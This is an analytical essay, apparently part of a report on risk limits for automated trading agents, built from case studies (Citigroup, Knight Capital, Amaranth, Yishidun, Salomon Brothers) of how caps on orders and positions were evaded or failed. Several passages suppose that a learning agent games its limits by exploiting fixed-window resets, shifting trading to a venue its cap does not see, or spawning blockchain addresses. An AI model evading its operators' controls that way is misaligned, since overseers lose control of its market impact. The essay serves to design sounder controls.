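Citigroup's London trading arm, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, had several incidents that involved order size. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes them in detail. (The PRA is the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms.)

In May 2018 a client wanted to move a holding of 3,516,027 shares in one company from another bank to Citigroup. Citigroup planned to buy and sell that number of shares in the same closing auction, so the two orders would have cancelled out. The exchange rejected both because each was above its cap of €20 million per order. Staff noticed the rejected purchase and split it into orders for 2,000,000 and 1,516,027 shares. Only the larger order reached the auction in time, and nobody noticed the rejected sale until the auction was over.

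The purchase therefore went through with no sale to offset it and no limit on its price. It pushed the closing price up, the price fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The cap was set in euros and did not adjust for the stock's trading volume. The full holding was about one and a half times the stock's average daily volume, so the piece that passed the cap was about 85% of a normal day's trading.

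Citigroup responded by updating CitiSmart, its algorithmic trading system, to check order values automatically against each exchange's limits and avoid breaching them. Its internal review concluded that the software should have been able to split large trades so that exchanges would not reject them. This is a sensible fix for an operational fault, and the notice treats the need to split the order as routine. But it also means that the exchange's cap no longer stopped a large trade and only determined how many orders it was split into.

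The larger accident came on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for value. The system created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks.

The order-entry system had hard blocks at $2 billion and 200 million shares for each stock. They stopped 58 of the orders, and the other 291 passed because each was below both caps. No hard block applied to the value of the whole basket. A softer warning was set at $100 million, but a data feed had failed, so it showed only that the total could not be found. It was at the bottom of a list of 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode the warnings that could be overridden.

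The regulators give different figures for what happened next. The PRA's notice refers to $196 billion of orders, while the press release of the FCA (2024), which fined the firm separately, gives $189 billion. The two figures describe different points in the process, as the stages set out in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) make clear:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
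| Stopped by hard blocks on single stocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196bn |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7bn |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189bn |

So $189 billion reached the algorithm itself. The press release also states that controls blocked $255 billion, the sum of the $248 billion and the $7 billion.

The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day in small child orders. It still sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% in the first five minutes of selling. The regulators say only that the sales "coincided" with the fall. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two fines came to almost £62 million.

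A hard block on the total would have cancelled the basket before any of it reached the market. The firm's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident. The London desk adopted the same level eleven days after the accident. The firm also cut the cap on each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. By itself, that lower cap would still let through 349 orders just below it, worth about $87 billion together.

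The FCA found, however, that one limit on single orders, a hard block at 95% of each stock's average daily volume, would have cancelled the whole basket. The firm already had such a block, but only for orders that bypassed CitiSmart. A cap tied to market volume catches an enormous mistake far better than a cap in dollars. Neither it nor the new $4 billion block is strict enough to prevent all disturbance, since $4 billion is nearly three times what the firm sold that morning.

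One CitiSmart control came closer to measuring the effect on the market. It suspended an order if the stock's price had moved too far from its level when the order arrived. This measured the whole move since then, unlike a collar whose reference price follows the market. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since, so the control suspended only eight orders on the day of the accident. The firm returned the threshold to 5% four days later.

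### Knight Capital: child orders without a stopping point

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it received 212 small orders from retail customers and turned them into more than 4 million executions. In about 45 minutes it traded over 397 million shares in 154 stocks, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

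Knight's order router received parent orders and sent child orders to the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, code the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the executed shares and stopped the child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In the summer of 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the signal that had formerly switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. When the 212 orders reached that server, the signal started the old code, which kept sending child orders long after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router did not receive that record.

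Knight's average execution was for about 100 shares, so no plausible cap on order size would have made a difference. The effect on prices came from the number of trades. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

The SEC found that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it. ESMA now expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order. That check would have stopped the router as soon as each customer's order was complete. The running total has to include child orders still waiting in the market as well as shares already executed.

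Knight's limits on holdings did not help either. The unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but no automated control connected that limit to the router. A limit on the net position (longs minus shorts) alone would have missed most of the problem, because Knight's long and short positions largely offset each other. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of long positions and $3.15 billion of short positions, which made its net position $350 million and its gross position (longs plus shorts) $6.65 billion.

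Knight's losses and Citigroup's 2022 sales were both accidents, and neither involved a learning agent. They are useful evidence about limits because the controls failed to stop large totals that nobody had tried to hide.

The two failures also call for different checks. At Citigroup the parent order itself was wrong and the child orders never exceeded it, so the firm needed a cap on the parent. Citigroup had a third kind of failure in May 2021, when a software bug switched off checks on child orders, including one for duplicates. Its system sent about 600 orders per second in a single stock. The exchange noticed first, and by the time staff stopped the system it had sent 1,066,493 orders.

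### What a cap on order size does achieve

A size cap catches many typing errors. It also prevents one order from sweeping through the order book before other traders can react, which helps in a thinly traded stock. For both purposes, the cap works best when set as a fraction of the stock's usual volume.

Combined with a message limit, a cap on order size limits how fast an agent can trade. Under a cap of 500 shares and a limit of one order per second, buying 60,000 shares takes about two minutes. That delay helps only if software is adding up the orders and can stop them. Otherwise, the price still moves, only later. At Citigroup, two monitoring teams missed or mishandled hundreds of alerts in the 14 minutes before the trader's cancellation.

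### Stopping just below a threshold

Instead of splitting orders, a trader can respond to a threshold by growing a position until it is just below it. European rules on short selling have allowed researchers to observe this directly. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Under EU rules that took effect in 2012, short sellers had to report a position confidentially to the regulator once it reached 0.2% of a company's share capital, and disclose it publicly at 0.5%.

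In *Flying under the Radar*, Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic (2021) used the confidential German reports to study positions that the public could not see. They found that positions accumulated just below the public threshold of 0.5%. If the threshold had no influence, the number of positions should decline smoothly as their size passes it. These investors had already reported to the regulator, so the most likely explanation is that they wanted to avoid publicity, and not merely the work of filing a report.

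Until late 2013, the public record of US share trades applied a size threshold to each trade, leaving out odd lots, which are trades of fewer than 100 shares. *What's Not There* (O'Hara, Yao and Ye, 2014) used Nasdaq data that included odd lots and found that they made up roughly a quarter of trades in the typical stock. They accounted for about a third of price discovery, the process by which trading brings new information into prices. This is consistent with informed traders using small orders to stay out of the public record. But software that splits orders to save costs also produces odd lots, so these figures alone don't establish the motive.

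Both thresholds trigger disclosure rather than cap trading, so the studies show only that professional traders adapt to thresholds they know about. A firm with learning agents can test for similar behaviour by plotting the sizes of an agent's orders and positions in simulation, then retraining the agent with a different cap. If sizes cluster just below the cap and the cluster moves with it, the cap is shaping the agent's behaviour. The absence of a cluster proves little, because an agent that already prefers orders of 500 shares will show none under a cap of 10,000.

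### Fixed and rolling windows

A learning agent may have no parent order to check its child orders against. The firm then has to limit the agent's total over a period and decide when that period begins.

With a fixed window, the count returns to zero at set times. Suppose an agent may buy 60,000 shares per clock hour. It can buy 60,000 at 10:59 and another 60,000 at 11:00, for a total of 120,000 within about a minute, without exceeding the limit in either hour. In the earlier example, doubling the quantity in this way raises the impact from 0.2% to 0.28% under the square-root law. An agent that observes the time and its remaining allowance could learn to trade this way if it is rewarded for buying quickly, and several agents waiting for a new allowance could all start at the same moment.

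A rolling window has no reset. Before each order, the software adds up everything the agent has sent during the last hour, and it blocks the order if the new total would be too high. In symbols, with a window of length W and a cap L, the rule is

Σ qᵢ ≤ L, summed over all orders sent between t − W and t,

where qᵢ is the size of order i and t is the present moment. If the agent buys 60,000 shares at 10:59, it can't buy any more until 11:59. No period of one hour can contain more than 60,000 shares, wherever it starts. Under the fixed window, an hour that straddles the reset can contain twice that.

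The software needs to keep a list of recent orders with their times and sizes, and remove each order once it is an hour old. To save memory, it can instead keep one subtotal per minute and drop each subtotal only once that whole minute has left the window, which makes the limit slightly stricter than the exact rule. Either way, the software should count an order when the agent sends it, because otherwise the agent could send many orders before any is filled. If the agent cancels an order, the software can subtract the unfilled part from the total once the exchange confirms the cancellation.

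Daily limits usually reset overnight, when many stock markets are closed, but some markets never close. Because Hyperliquid trades around the clock, Barone and Lillo measured its daily volume over the 24 hours starting with each order instead of over the calendar day.

A rolling window still permits a large total over a longer time. With a cap of 60,000 shares per rolling hour, an agent can buy 420,000 in a trading day of six and a half hours if it uses its full allowance at the open and again every hour. That is 7% of the daily volume in the example, with an expected impact of about 0.5%. A firm can apply several limits at once, such as 60,000 shares in any hour and 150,000 in any day, and require each order to meet all of them. The longest window should cover the time over which earlier purchases still affect the price. Since researchers disagree about how much of the impact is permanent,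 a firm has to estimate that time from its own trades and choose a longer window when unsure.

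## Moving activity to another venue

A rolling window on one venue counts only what an agent buys there. This matters most when another venue lists the same contract, or one so similar that traders treat the two as interchangeable. Arbitrage then keeps the two prices together, so a purchase on either venue raises both. If the first venue also has no information about positions on the second, every order it accepts can comply with its cap while the agent's total across both venues keeps growing.

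### How buying on one venue moves the price on the other

Arbitrage means buying something at a lower price in one place and selling it at the same moment at a higher price in another. Suppose venues A and B both list a natural gas contract at $8.000, and a trader has reached the cap on A. The trader buys 2,000 contracts on B instead, which pushes the price there to $8.020. An arbitrageur then sells on B and buys on A, which lowers the price on B and raises it on A. The arbitrageur ends up long on A and short on B, with no overall exposure to the price of gas, and has in effect passed part of the trader's purchase on to the capped venue.

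Let each contract bought on a venue raise its price by λ. The trader buys Q contracts on B, and arbitrageurs carry q of them over to A. The price rises by λq on A and by λ(Q − q) on B. Arbitrage stops paying once the gap between the prices has shrunk to the arbitrageurs' cost, d, so

λ(Q − q) − λq = d,

and the price on A rises by

λq = (λQ − d)/2.

If λ is a thousandth of a cent and d is 0.4 cents, the price rises by 0.8 cents on A and 1.2 cents on B. If the trader had bought all 2,000 contracts on A, the price would have risen by 1.2 cents on A and 0.8 cents on B. The cap on A therefore reduces the rise in A's price by 0.4 cents, which equals d, so a cap on one venue achieves less as arbitrage becomes cheaper.

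Arbitrage in US natural gas between the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) and its rival ICE was cheap. Newsome (2007), in *Testimony of Dr. James Newsome*, told a Senate hearing about computer programs that sent orders to one exchange whenever its price got out of line with the other's. Newsome, then NYMEX's chief executive, put the usual gap between the two gas prices at about half a cent to 1.2 cents.

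A learning agent can end up on the second venue without understanding any of this. When a mask blocks further purchases at A, purchases at B are among its best remaining actions.

### Two exchanges, one gas price

The best-documented case involves human traders rather than learning agents. Amaranth Advisors, an $8 billion hedge fund, collapsed in September 2006. *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), a staff report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs its trading using millions of transactions from the fund, other traders and both exchanges.

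The NYMEX contract was a future for 10,000 MMBtu (million British thermal units) of gas. Anyone who still held it at expiry had to deliver or accept the gas in Louisiana. The ICE contract was a swap that settled in cash. One side paid the other the difference between the agreed price and the final price, which ICE set equal to NYMEX's. Each swap covered only 2,500 MMBtu, so four swaps count as one future when positions are added up. A firm with 9,000 futures and 16,000 swaps has the equivalent of 13,000 futures.

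The rules at NYMEX and ICE differed much more than the contracts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, supervised NYMEX and required it to police its traders' positions. A law passed in 2000 exempted electronic energy platforms for large traders, so ICE had no such duty.

NYMEX had a fixed limit of 1,000 net contracts, but only for a contract's last three trading days. At other times it used "accountability levels" of 12,000 net contracts, for a single month and for all months combined. A trader who exceeded a level faced a review, after which NYMEX could raise the level or order the trader to reduce the position, and it repeatedly raised Amaranth's levels.

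### Amaranth moves to ICE

Amaranth was betting that gas for winter delivery would become more expensive relative to gas for other months. By the end of July 2006 it was long 80,000 contracts for January 2007 and 60,000 for March, and short 80,000 for April. It was also short nearly 60,000 contracts for September 2006 and 42,000 for October. The January position alone represented as much gas as all US households used in January 2007.

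When NYMEX reviewed Amaranth on 24 July, it could see that the fund was short 54,074 September contracts. It had no figures for the fund's positions on ICE, where Amaranth was short another 16,879 and held a third of its January position.

On 8 August, NYMEX told Amaranth that it held too much of the September future, about 45% of all the contracts outstanding, and that the exchange was generally comfortable with about a third. Amaranth's first response was to move the position to another month, buying back September futures and selling October ones. These are its futures positions on NYMEX alone:

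| Date | September | October | Both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −53,979 | −47,995 | −101,974 |
| 8 August | −48,600 | −55,650 | −104,250 |
| 9 August | −24,290 | −73,210 | −97,500 |
| 10 August | −24,277 | −63,994 | −88,271 |

NYMEX objected on 9 August that Amaranth's October position was now too large as well, and the next day told the fund to start reducing it immediately. By 11 August Amaranth had cut its September position to about 22,000 futures, or 29% of the total, and NYMEX was satisfied.

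But as the fund cut its futures, it built up the matching swaps on ICE. The totals for the two exchanges together show how little the order achieved:

| Date | September | October | Both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of July (approximate) | −60,000 | −42,000 | −102,000 |
| 21 August | −56,423 | −113,451 | −169,874 |
| 25 August | −60,992 | −111,651 | −172,643 |
| 28 August | −96,403 | −82,164 | −178,567 |
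| 29 August | −104,707 | −90,232 | −194,939 |

On 28 August alone, Amaranth sold 37,275 September contracts on ICE's electronic exchange, more than 40% of the exchange's trading in that contract that day. When the contract expired the next day, the fund's combined position was more than 100 times NYMEX's fixed limit.

The fund's lead gas trader, Brian Hunter, knew that ICE had no expiration limits, and in a message in April he had called this "nice". An agent could have produced the same figures without knowing this, just by finding that ICE accepted more of its orders.

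### How far the trading moved prices

The last day of the September contract shows most clearly that the two exchanges worked as one market. NYMEX had asked Amaranth not to trade heavily in the final half hour, because the average price in that period becomes the final settlement price. Amaranth stopped selling on NYMEX at about 1:15 p.m. and on ICE shortly afterwards. Until then its sales had roughly matched the purchases of Centaurus, a hedge fund that was betting the other way. In the last 45 minutes Centaurus bought nearly 10,000 contracts on ICE and about 3,000 on NYMEX. The September price rose by about 60 cents, nearly 10%, in the final hour, and Amaranth lost almost $600 million that day.

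Most of the buying was on ICE, and the NYMEX price rose with it, as the arbitrage argument predicts. But Centaurus was also buying on NYMEX, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ICE buying.

More broadly, the subcommittee found that Amaranth's trades largely caused the unusually wide gap between winter and summer prices in 2006. The strongest evidence comes from single days, such as 31 July, when the fund bought nearly 26,000 March contracts and sold about 24,000 for April. It accounted for 68% of NYMEX trading in the March future and 59% of electronic trading in the ICE swap. The gap between the March and April prices widened by 72 cents that day. It later shrank from $2.49 on 25 August to 58 cents on 21 September, the fund's last day of gas trading, when the fund could no longer afford to add to its positions.

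The subcommittee's minority staff supported the recommendations but were less sure about the cause. They thought Amaranth might at times have been responding to the market, and that prices might have fallen in September because the hurricane season was ending quietly. July had also brought a record heat wave. Till (2007), in *A Review of the U.S. Senate Report on the Amaranth Debacle*, warned against confusing correlation with causation. She cited CFTC economists who had found no link between managed funds' positions and gas price changes in 2003 and 2004, but accepted that such findings might not apply to positions as extreme as Amaranth's.

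The effect on prices over the whole summer therefore remains uncertain. But the position records establish that NYMEX's order failed, and that finding does not depend on any assumption about prices.

### ICE's reply

Two weeks after the report's release, ICE's chief executive responded in *Testimony of Jeffrey C. Sprecher* (Sprecher, 2007) that a cash-settled swap needs no position limit. Near expiry, a trader who holds most of the physically settled futures can force up the price by demanding more gas than the sellers can deliver. A swap holder can't demand gas, and Sprecher quoted the CFTC's view that a large position in a cash-settled contract therefore can't affect its price at expiry.

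That is a good argument about deliveries, but arbitrage carries price changes between the swap and the future even when no one delivers gas. A large swap position can also give its holder a reason to manipulate the futures price. Someone short 100,000 contracts through swaps gains $10 million for every cent they push down NYMEX's settlement price. The simulated manipulator that Shearer and Rauterberg studied had the same kind of incentive, losing money in one market to gain more from outside holdings.

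Sprecher also pointed out that NYMEX had its own cash-settled gas swap, virtually identical to ICE's and with no position limit, which Amaranth had also traded. According to Newsome, NYMEX counted its swap and future together when it checked accountability levels in 2006, so it could review the combined holding and order a cut. Nobody had that power over the ICE swap, though if the lack of a fixed limit was a fault, both exchanges shared it. According to a trade article that Sprecher quoted, NYMEX lifted limits on its swap early in 2007, which suggests that some restriction had applied when Amaranth was trading.

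Including the swap could also make NYMEX more lenient. On 4 August, Amaranth held 51% of September futures on NYMEX, but only 18% of all September contracts there when the exchange also counted options and swaps, because these enlarged the market proportionally more than Amaranth's position. NYMEX had relied on such lower percentages when it left the fund alone in June. A firm's cap can loosen in the same way if it is set as a share of the market, but not if it is set as a number of contracts, converted to a common size.

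Sprecher was largely right about access to information. The CFTC could demand data from ICE and began to do so regularly after the collapse. NYMEX received no routine data from ICE, and Newsome called the shift "undetectable". The subcommittee concluded that NYMEX never had the legal authority to get a complete view of Amaranth's holdings. But Newsome acknowledged that NYMEX's rules gave it broad authority to request information about positions above the accountability levels, so it could have asked Amaranth. Even with a complete answer, NYMEX could not have ordered Amaranth to reduce its positions on ICE.

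Sprecher also points out that NYMEX's fixed limit covered only three days, so the August order was a decision by its staff and not an automatic cap. This makes the case weaker evidence about mechanical limits than it first appears. Still, if software had blocked new NYMEX orders at 12,000 contracts, Amaranth could have moved its trading to another venue just as it did.

NYMEX later tried to close the gap alone. From February 2007, a trader who wanted to exceed the 1,000-contract limit on the last trading day had to disclose all positions, on any venue, tied to the NYMEX settlement price. Over the next five expiries, only two traders made the disclosure, while others cut their NYMEX positions to avoid it. Average volume was 18% lower on the last day, and 39% lower in the final half hour, than for the same contract months a year earlier. Newsome presumed that the trading had moved to unregulated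 venues. He had a commercial interest in tighter rules for ICE, and calmer gas prices may explain some of the fall. Still, the figures suggest that a venue acting alone can lose trading while learning little about positions held elsewhere.

### US limits on linked contracts

In 2008, Congress extended the CFTC's authority to contracts that traded on exempt platforms and played a significant part in setting prices. The CFTC applied the new rules to ICE's gas swap in 2009, and ICE then had to police positions in it. But a trader can still hold up to twice the intended total if two venues each apply their own limit.

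Federal limits generally apply to a trader's total position across all exchanges and the over-the-counter market, where two parties deal privately. According to the CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives*, rules adopted in 2020 cover 25 physically settled core futures, including NYMEX natural gas, along with contracts linked to their prices. They also cover swaps with identical material terms, even if the contract size differs. The CFTC counts a trader's total in futures equivalents, which puts options and contracts of different sizes on one scale.

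In the spot month, the period just before a contract expires, physically settled and cash-settled contracts still have separate limits of the same size. A speculator in corn may be long 1,200 contracts of each kind, or 2,400 in all, but can't subtract one kind from the other. If that were allowed, a trader could hold 50,000 physically settled contracts against an equal and opposite position in cash-settled ones, report a net position of zero, and still demand an enormous delivery. Separate limits guard against a squeeze on deliveries, but they allow a larger total position.

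Natural gas has the loosest version of these rules. The spot-month limit is 2,000 physically settled contracts, but the cash-settled limit of 2,000 applies separately to each exchange, with a further 2,000 for over-the-counter swaps. If n exchanges list a cash-settled gas contract, a trader can hold

2,000 + 2,000n + 2,000

contracts in the same direction, which comes to 8,000 with two exchanges. A trader with no physically settled contracts can instead hold 10,000 cash-settled ones on each exchange and another 10,000 in swaps, or 30,000 in all. That is well below Amaranth's 104,707 at the September expiry, but it grows with every exchange that lists the contract. A firm that wants to limit its total influence on the gas price needs its own cap on the sum, since it can comply with each federal limit and still be several times over the figure for any one venue.

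Outside the spot month, federal limits apply only to nine agricultural contracts and those linked to them. Exchanges must set their own limits or accountability levels for energy and metals. Amaranth's positions for January and March 2007, which it built months before expiry, would face no federal cap today.

### UK limits run by the venues

In the UK, responsibility for position limits passed from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to trading venues under rules that took effect on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Preparing for the UK's new commodity derivatives regime* (2025). The FCA's policy statement *PS25/1* explains that the limits now apply to a narrower set of "critical" contracts, those in which disorderly trading would most harm the market's users. The FCA expected to spare firms unnecessary costs by leaving out most commodity derivatives.

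There are 14 critical contracts, including aluminium and tin on the London Metal Exchange, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority policy statement* (2025). Traders can't avoid a limit simply by switching to a related contract. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes PS25/1 on reforming the commodity derivatives regulatory framework* (2025) reports that a venue's members and their clients must add their positions in related contracts to those in the critical one. The limits cover both the spot month and other months, so for metals they reach further ahead than the US federal limits. Venues may also set accountability thresholds for the other months.

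What the total includes depends partly on the venue. After consultation, the FCA gave venues more discretion over which closely related contracts outside the limits to include. A venue knows its own products, but it also earns fees from trading in them. NYMEX's repeated increases for Amaranth show how generously an exchange can use its discretion.

A venue can see the positions that traders hold on its own systems, but its view of over-the-counter positions is less certain. The FCA's web page for the policy statement *PS25/1* (2025) says venues will get a clearer picture of the risks from "relevant" over-the-counter positions, depending on the features of each market. The legal text, the FCA's *Commodity Derivatives (Position Limits, Position Management and Perimeter) Instrument 2025* (2025), defines accountability thresholds as controls on critical and related contracts traded on the venue's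 own systems, so a similar contract on a competing exchange falls outside the definition.

This gap matters less when no other exchange lists a close substitute for a contract. Aluminium futures also trade in Shanghai, where London venues have no authority, but differences in currency, taxes and delivery points make arbitrage between the two cities more expensive than it was between NYMEX and ICE. A London limit on aluminium should therefore affect the London price more than NYMEX's order affected the price of gas.

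## Spreading activity over accounts and legal entities

NYMEX couldn't see Amaranth's swaps on ICE, but an exchange can see every position in its own contracts. Many of its caps, however, apply to one account or client at a time. Such a cap limits a trader only if more accounts are hard to get, or if the exchange adds up all the accounts the trader controls.

### What an extra account is worth

Spreading purchases over several accounts on one venue doesn't make them cheaper, because all the accounts trade in the same order book. Firms have ordinary reasons to keep separate accounts, such as telling clients or strategies apart. Without such a reason, a trader who adds an account mainly gains more room under the caps.

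Suppose a trader expects a share to rise by three cents and pays only the market-wide cost from the earlier model, k·Q², with k at $0.00000025. The net gain is largest, at $900, when the trader buys 60,000 shares. With a cap of 10,000 shares per account, the first account earns $275. Each further account adds $50 less than the one before: $225, $175, $125, $75 and $25. If accounts are free, the trader opens six and buys as much as without a cap. If each extra account costs $100 in fees, paperwork and the risk of a penalty, the trader stops at four accounts and 40,000 shares. The cap holds the trader to 10,000 shares only if an extra account costs more than $225.

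If the exchange applies the cap to the sum of a trader's accounts, opening more accounts doesn't help the trader get round it, but the exchange has to know which accounts belong together. When a trader uses accounts in other people's names, the exchange's records show unrelated customers, and only the trader knows the total. Companies in the same group are easier to connect because their ownership is usually on record, but somebody still has to decide whether they count as one trader. The American firm Jane Street, for example, traded in India through several entities. When several agents work for one firm and each has its own allowance, the firm already has all the numbers but may not have software that adds them up.

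### Yishidun's borrowed accounts

The closest precedent for automated trading through many accounts comes from China. Yishidun International Trade, a company controlled by two Russians that called itself Eastern Dragon in English, used high-speed programs to trade futures on Chinese share indices. According to *伊世顿公司操纵期货市场案一审宣判* (Xinhua, 2017), a Shanghai court found that from June 2013 the company borrowed or bought control of 26 accounts, 19 in the names of individuals and seven in the names of companies, and ran them together with its own. The court also found that between 1 June and 6 July 2015, as Chinese share prices began to collapse, the company traded 3.77 million contracts and made 389 million yuan, or about $57 million. Spread evenly over 27 accounts and about 25 trading days, this would have been around 5,600 contracts per account per day.

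Some reports give the number of borrowed accounts as 31. Bloomberg's *China's HFT Criminal Case a Taste of Official Post-Crash Policy* (2016) attributes that figure to the Shanghai police, who also put the illicit profits at more than 2 billion yuan. The police made these claims before the trial, so the court's figures deserve more weight. The profit figures may differ partly because the court counted only five weeks.

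In June 2017 the court convicted Yishidun of manipulating the futures market, fined it 300 million yuan and confiscated the 389 million. Two of its executives received suspended prison sentences. An employee of its futures broker, who had helped it obtain the accounts, received five years for manipulation and embezzlement combined.

According to Caixin's *High-Frequency Trader Found Guilty of Manipulating Futures Market* (2017), the company argued that the court had found only that its trading system gave it a speed advantage, not that its strategy distorted the market. It also cited an independent audit that had found nothing other countries would call manipulation. The company said the fine was at the low end of the range because of how the court had ruled on its strategy, whereas Xinhua attributes the leniency to the company's admission of guilt and show of remorse. The police had also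 accused Yishidun of trading with itself and placing large batches of orders far from the market price, but Xinhua's account of the findings mentions neither.

### Which limits the accounts helped it avoid

The courts later published the case as a model for other judges in *人民法院依法惩治金融犯罪典型案例（一）*, a collection of financial crime cases. The summary says that Yishidun evaded the China Financial Futures Exchange's "supervisory measures" by hiding that it controlled the accounts and that many of them were trading at high frequency. It names none of those measures. The only specific checks it mentions are the futures brokers' checks on a customer's funds and positions, which Yishidun avoided by connecting its own order system directly to the exchange, not by using the extra accounts.

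Caixin's chronology shows that the exchange introduced its well-known daily limit of ten contracts per investor in August or September 2015, after the trading had ended, so the accounts weren't a way round that limit. They may instead have got round limits like those listed in the exchange's later rules, *实际控制关系账户管理办法* (2021), which include caps on a client's positions and new trades, and thresholds for the number of orders cancelled. A high-frequency program sends and cancels orders constantly, so thresholds of that kind could easily have constrained a single account. The court's summary leaves open whether the same thresholds applied in 2015 and whether Yishidun was near them.

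The ten-contract limit shows that a very tight cap can limit a trader even when its activity is spread over many accounts. Under that cap, 27 accounts could have opened and closed 270 contracts a day, for 540 trades, whereas Yishidun had been making about 150,000. But the 2015 measures also affected everyone else. By June 2016, trading in futures on the CSI 300, the main index of large Chinese companies, had fallen by 99.5% from a year earlier. Much higher fees and margin requirements contributed to the fall, so it's unclear how much of it the cap caused.

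The exchange had doubled the limit to 20 contracts by the time it automated the check in January 2018. In an example from its notice, *关于升级技术系统前端风控功能的通知* (2017), a client has opened 11 contracts in one index future that day and has unfilled orders to open another five. The system accepts a new order for up to four contracts but rejects an order for five, because it could take the total to 21. Hedging trades are exempt. According to the notice, the check covers only a single client and cannot prevent excessive trading by a group of accounts under common control.

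The 2021 rules cover such groups. The exchange adds up their orders, trades and positions and compares the totals with the limits for a single client. Clients have to declare the accounts they control, and the exchange can question those it suspects of hiding a connection. But it can only include accounts it has connected. Yishidun had concealed the connections between its accounts for two years, so an aggregation rule alone would not have stopped it.

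### Salomon Brothers and the 35% rule

Salomon Brothers, then one of the largest dealers in US government debt, used its customers' names in a similar way without automation. The US Treasury sells notes at auction, and in 1991 no bidder could buy more than 35% of an issue. A buyer who holds most of an issue can charge high prices to traders who have promised to deliver notes they don't yet own.

At the auction of five-year notes in February 1991, Salomon entered three bids of $3.15 billion each, one in its own name and two in the names of customers who knew nothing about them. According to an SEC order (Release 34-31554), demand at the winning yield was too high to fill every bid in full, so each of the three was filled at 54%, or $1.701 billion. Salomon ended up with $5.103 billion, or 56.7% of the notes sold.

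Those figures imply an issue of $9 billion, and 35% of that is $3.15 billion. Each bid was therefore exactly as large as the cap allowed, and the three together came to 105% of the issue. Each name received only 18.9% of the notes, so anyone checking a single name would have seen a total far below the limit. The rationing gave Salomon a second reason to enter several bids, since a bidder who expects to receive about half of each bid can get more notes by entering more bids.

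After the auction Paul Mozer, who ran the government trading desk, told a clerk to write tickets recording the two customers' allocations as sales to their accounts. Salomon then bought the notes for itself. In August 1991 the firm admitted breaking the 35% rule this way in February and at an auction of four-year notes in December 1990, according to American Banker's *Salomon Says It Broke Treasury Bidding Rules, Suspends Two Managers*.

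In the May 1991 auction of two-year notes, by contrast, the customers were actively involved. The Los Angeles Times' *Cornering the Market* (1991), which draws on Salomon's report to Congress, lists bids of $4.2 billion in Salomon's name, $4.287 billion for the Quantum Fund and $2 billion for Tiger Investments. Mozer had dined with Tiger's representatives two days earlier. Salomon also financed both funds' purchases, which brought its direct and indirect stake to 94% of the market. In August, Salomon admitted only that it had failed to disclose notes it had agreed to buy before the auction, which it called an apparent oversight.

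The reforms dealt mainly with false names. In September 1991 the Treasury began requiring customers to confirm in writing that bids in their names were genuine, as the Los Angeles Times reported at the time. The *Joint Report on the Government Securities Market* (1992), by the Treasury, SEC and Federal Reserve, describes spot checks on customers' bids and a confirmation system for every customer awarded more than $500 million. It also recommends a law to make false written statements to the issuer an explicit violation of securities law. Before the scandal, none of the agencies had authority to examine dealers for compliance with the auction rules.

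Confirmation would have exposed the February bids. It would have achieved much less in May, because the funds could have confirmed that they wanted the notes. To catch the May arrangement, the Treasury would have needed to know who was paying for the purchases and what the parties had agreed. The joint report also announced a single published set of auction rules. These rules, now Part 356 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, treat a company and the affiliates it controls as one bidder unless the Treasury recognises them as separate. That prevents a group from multiplying its allowance by bidding through subsidiaries, but Quantum and Tiger were not Salomon's subsidiaries.

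Another reform lets the Treasury sell more of an issue that stays scarce for a long time, whatever caused the shortage and without having to identify anyone. The agencies expected this to make squeezes much less likely. They disagreed about whether the Treasury also needed a reserve power to demand reports from holders of large positions. The Federal Reserve Board argued that the power to sell more notes made the reporting power unnecessary.

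### Markets where a new account costs nothing

On many cryptocurrency exchanges that run on a public blockchain, an account is an address, which software can generate instantly without proof of identity. Extra accounts are practically free, so a per-account cap doesn't stop anyone who wants to exceed it. Barone and Lillo's study of Hyperliquid grouped trades by address, so a trader who used five addresses would have appeared as five smaller traders. A learning agent that can create addresses could do so as part of its ordinary trading, unless its designer restricts it to a fixed list.

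Limits in such markets have to work without any information about who owns what, and collateral can do this if the requirement is proportional. Suppose every position requires collateral worth 5% of its value. A trader with $500,000 can hold $10 million, whether in one account or in a hundred. But exchanges often charge a higher rate on large positions, because these are harder to close, and then splitting pays. If the rate is 5% on the first $1 million and 10% on the rest, the same trader can hold only $5.5 million in one account:

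0.05 × $1 million + 0.10 × $4.5 million = $500,000.

With ten accounts holding $50,000 each, every account stays in the cheaper band and the trader is back to $10 million. In general, if M(x) is the collateral for a position of size x, splitting can't reduce the total requirement as long as

M(x + y) ≤ M(x) + M(y)

for any two positions x and y in the same direction. A schedule with rising rates fails this test, so the rule that best reflects the danger of a large position is also the one that splitting defeats.

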